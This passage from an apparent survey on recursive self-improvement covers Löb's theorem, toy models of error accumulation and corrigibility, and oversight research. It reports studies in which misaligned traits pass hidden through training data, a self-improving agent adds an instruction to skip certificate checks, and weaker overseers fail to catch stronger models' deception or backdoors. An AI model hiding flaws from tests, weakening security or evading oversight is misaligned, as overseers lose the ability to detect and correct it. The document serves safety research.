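The argument requires only that T can combine proofs, recognise its own proofs, and form sentences like L. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the same problem makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent for agents that can reason about their own beliefs. Models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy often use these logics.

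Researchers have found several ways around the theorem, but each weakens the original requirement:

| Proposed solution | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|
| Give the successor a weaker formal system | Each generation can prove less than the last |
| Let the successor find proofs but not act | The successor is no longer an independent agent |
| Change the logic | At least one standard rule of reasoning |
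| Use probabilities instead of proofs | Certainty that the successor is safe |

The first solution limits the length of the chain. Let T₀ be a basic system, and let each later system add the assumption that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent using T₅₀ can trust a successor that uses T₄₉, which can trust one that uses T₄₈. The fiftieth successor uses T₀, so it cannot approve another successor in this way.

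*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes a successor that only looks for proofs. Trusting a successor to act is hard because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might ever make. If the successor only looks for proofs, the first agent can deal with proposed actions one at a time. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean allowing changes to only some parts of its code.

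*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) develops the probabilistic approach, to which Löb's theorem does not apply. In its framework, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not choose to modify that version when it could. The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan for every possible situation at once. If a plan's value depends only on the behaviour it produces, such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because an equally good plan produces the same behaviour without modification.

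Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent must work out all its future choices in advance, whereas a realistic agent has to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict. Their second theorem covers an agent that decides one situation at a time, but it assumes that separate decisions never undermine one another. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and present their results as mathematical sketches.

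A theorem of this kind shows that an agent has no reason to change itself, but not that the agent is safe, since a harmful agent could be just as stable. The base case, that the first version is safe, still has to be established separately.

Language models act without requiring a proof first, so Löb's theorem does not directly prevent one from building or checking another. The theorem matters more for designs like the Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. The difference between approving one action and trusting every future judgement still matters for language models, because a model can test a particular piece of its successor's code much more easily than it can show that the successor's judgement will always be sound.

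### Two models of how errors build up

Two simple models illustrate how much depends on whether later generations correct earlier errors. Their numbers do not come from measurements of real systems.

In the first model, each generation either keeps the desired property or loses it permanently. If each has a 0.99 probability of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that 50 generations all keep it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

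| Chance that one generation keeps the property | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.819 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

A developer who wants a 95% chance of success over 50 generations therefore needs a failure rate of about one in 1,000 per generation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 3,000 handovers without a failure. The developer is unlikely to have such a record before relying on the method.

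The figure of 0.605 also depends on the failures being independent. Suppose the only danger is a 1% chance that the alignment method has a fundamental flaw, which would ruin the first handover. If the first handover succeeds, so do the others, and the overall chance of success is 0.99. If each generation instead has a 1% chance of failure and no two failures happen in the same chain, the overall chance of success is 0.5.

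The second model allows for correction. Let e(n) be how far generation n deviates from what its developers intended:

e(n+1) = r·e(n) + s

Here r is the share of the deviation that a successor inherits, and s is the new deviation that each generation adds. If r is below 1, the deviation settles at s/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, it keeps growing. The table starts from zero deviation, adds one unit per generation, and treats more than 10 units as unsafe:

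| r | After 10 generations | After 50 | Eventual level | First unsafe generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | none |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 | none |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 | 14 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | no limit | 11 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit | 8 |

Christiano claims that corrigibility has a basin of attraction, which here means that r is below 1 for systems that start close enough to being corrigible. In the row for 0.95, the deviation settles at twice the safe level, so an r below 1 is not sufficient. Correction also has to be strong compared with the new errors.

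The claim also applies only inside the basin, so Christiano's ravine protects against gradual drift but not against rare large failures. Suppose that r is 0.8 within 10 units of the intended behaviour and above 1 beyond that. The deviation caused by small errors then settles at 5 units, but a jump of 6 units would push the system out of the basin, and its deviation would then grow. If each generation has a 1% chance of such a jump, the chance of 50 generations without one is again 0.605.

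Correction also works only on errors that someone can detect. Suppose each generation removes half of the visible deviation it inherits, then adds 0.9 units of visible deviation and 0.1 units of hidden deviation, which no generation removes. The visible deviation settles at 1.8 units, but the hidden deviation keeps growing, so the total passes 10 units in generation 83 while every test still shows 1.8.

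*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a similar argument without equations. It compares developers to engineers who test a cargo ship on a lake. The engineers can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Shipbuilders can estimate the force of the waves and strengthen the hull, whereas developers have no comparable theory of how an AI will change after it has helped run ten large research projects and redesigned itself along the way. Developers can easily train away a bad behaviour they have seen, but this may only teach the model to pass the test.

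The essay's author accepts that each fix improves the odds, but still concludes that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". That conclusion rests on rough estimates of how many undetectable flaws are plausible, which the author admits could be biased in either direction. Clymer compares a self-correcting system to a ball that rolls back to the middle of a bowl, but is also unsure whether the comparison holds in practice.

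Developers could try to measure r by deliberately giving two models deviations of 4 and 8 units, having each model build a successor, and measuring the successors. If the successors deviate by 3 and 5 units, then r is 0.5, s is 1, and the deviation should settle at 2 units. The result would cover only flaws that the developers can plant and measure, and both r and s could change as models become more capable.

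### Flaws that pass to successors

Two experiments suggest that some flaws pass to later models with little or no correction. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on these sequences, which contained nothing about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

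Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers. A model that writes training data for its successor could therefore pass on a flaw that nobody can find by reading the data.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A developer can reduce the risk by using data from a model with a different origin, but a chain in which each version starts from the same base model lacks this protection.

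In the other experiment, the flaw was in plain text. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a study by Roesner and Kohno of Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that involved self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip checking whether a website's certificate is genuine.

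Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. In the second error model, r was close to 1 for this flaw, since later rounds did not remove it. A person who read the instructions could have found the flaw, unlike the trait hidden in the numbers.

Pu and colleagues use the term recursive self-improvement for systems that can also revise how they make later updates. They found that studies of such revised methods examined gains in ability more directly than whether safety constraints and human control survived. They recommend testing a revised method by starting from one version of a system and updating it separately with the old and new methods, on equal budgets. When the method changes, developers also need to reassess the tests and safeguards that depend on it. For example, an error budget for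 a self-modifying agent gives little assurance if the agent can change its own tests.

### Weaker models as judges of stronger ones

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) estimates how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one. Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat an overseer. They used the results to calculate how well a nested chain would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

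They measured strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger player should score about 91% in a direct contest. Even with the best number of steps between the weakest overseer and a system 400 points above it, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | Chance that nested oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden opponent) | 13.5% |
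| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances were lower for larger gaps. The calculations use simple games, and real overseers could have advantages that the games leave out, such as being able to inspect a model's internal activity. But the results count against the idea that small gaps are enough. Adding steps makes each check easier, but it also adds another chance to fail. Results also differ between games, so a developer who tested oversight only in debates would be far too optimistic about backdoors.

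Models already do well at alignment research when they can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This result supports the hope that models can correct visible deviations in their successors. It provides less evidence about flaws that nobody has defined yet, because each failure in the study came with a measure of success.

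Models are much weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least as well as that model about 4% of the time, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored near or below chance.

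The rerun used only 92 pairs, so a model that scores 50% could still have a true rate of about 60%, and the results do not show that the newer models are worse judges than the earlier one. But there is also no evidence that judgement is improving along with other abilities, as Clymer's first condition requires. Asking more models would help only if they made different mistakes. A majority of three independent judges, each right 60% of the time, would be right about 65% of the time, and using three copies of the same model would probably improve accuracy by less.
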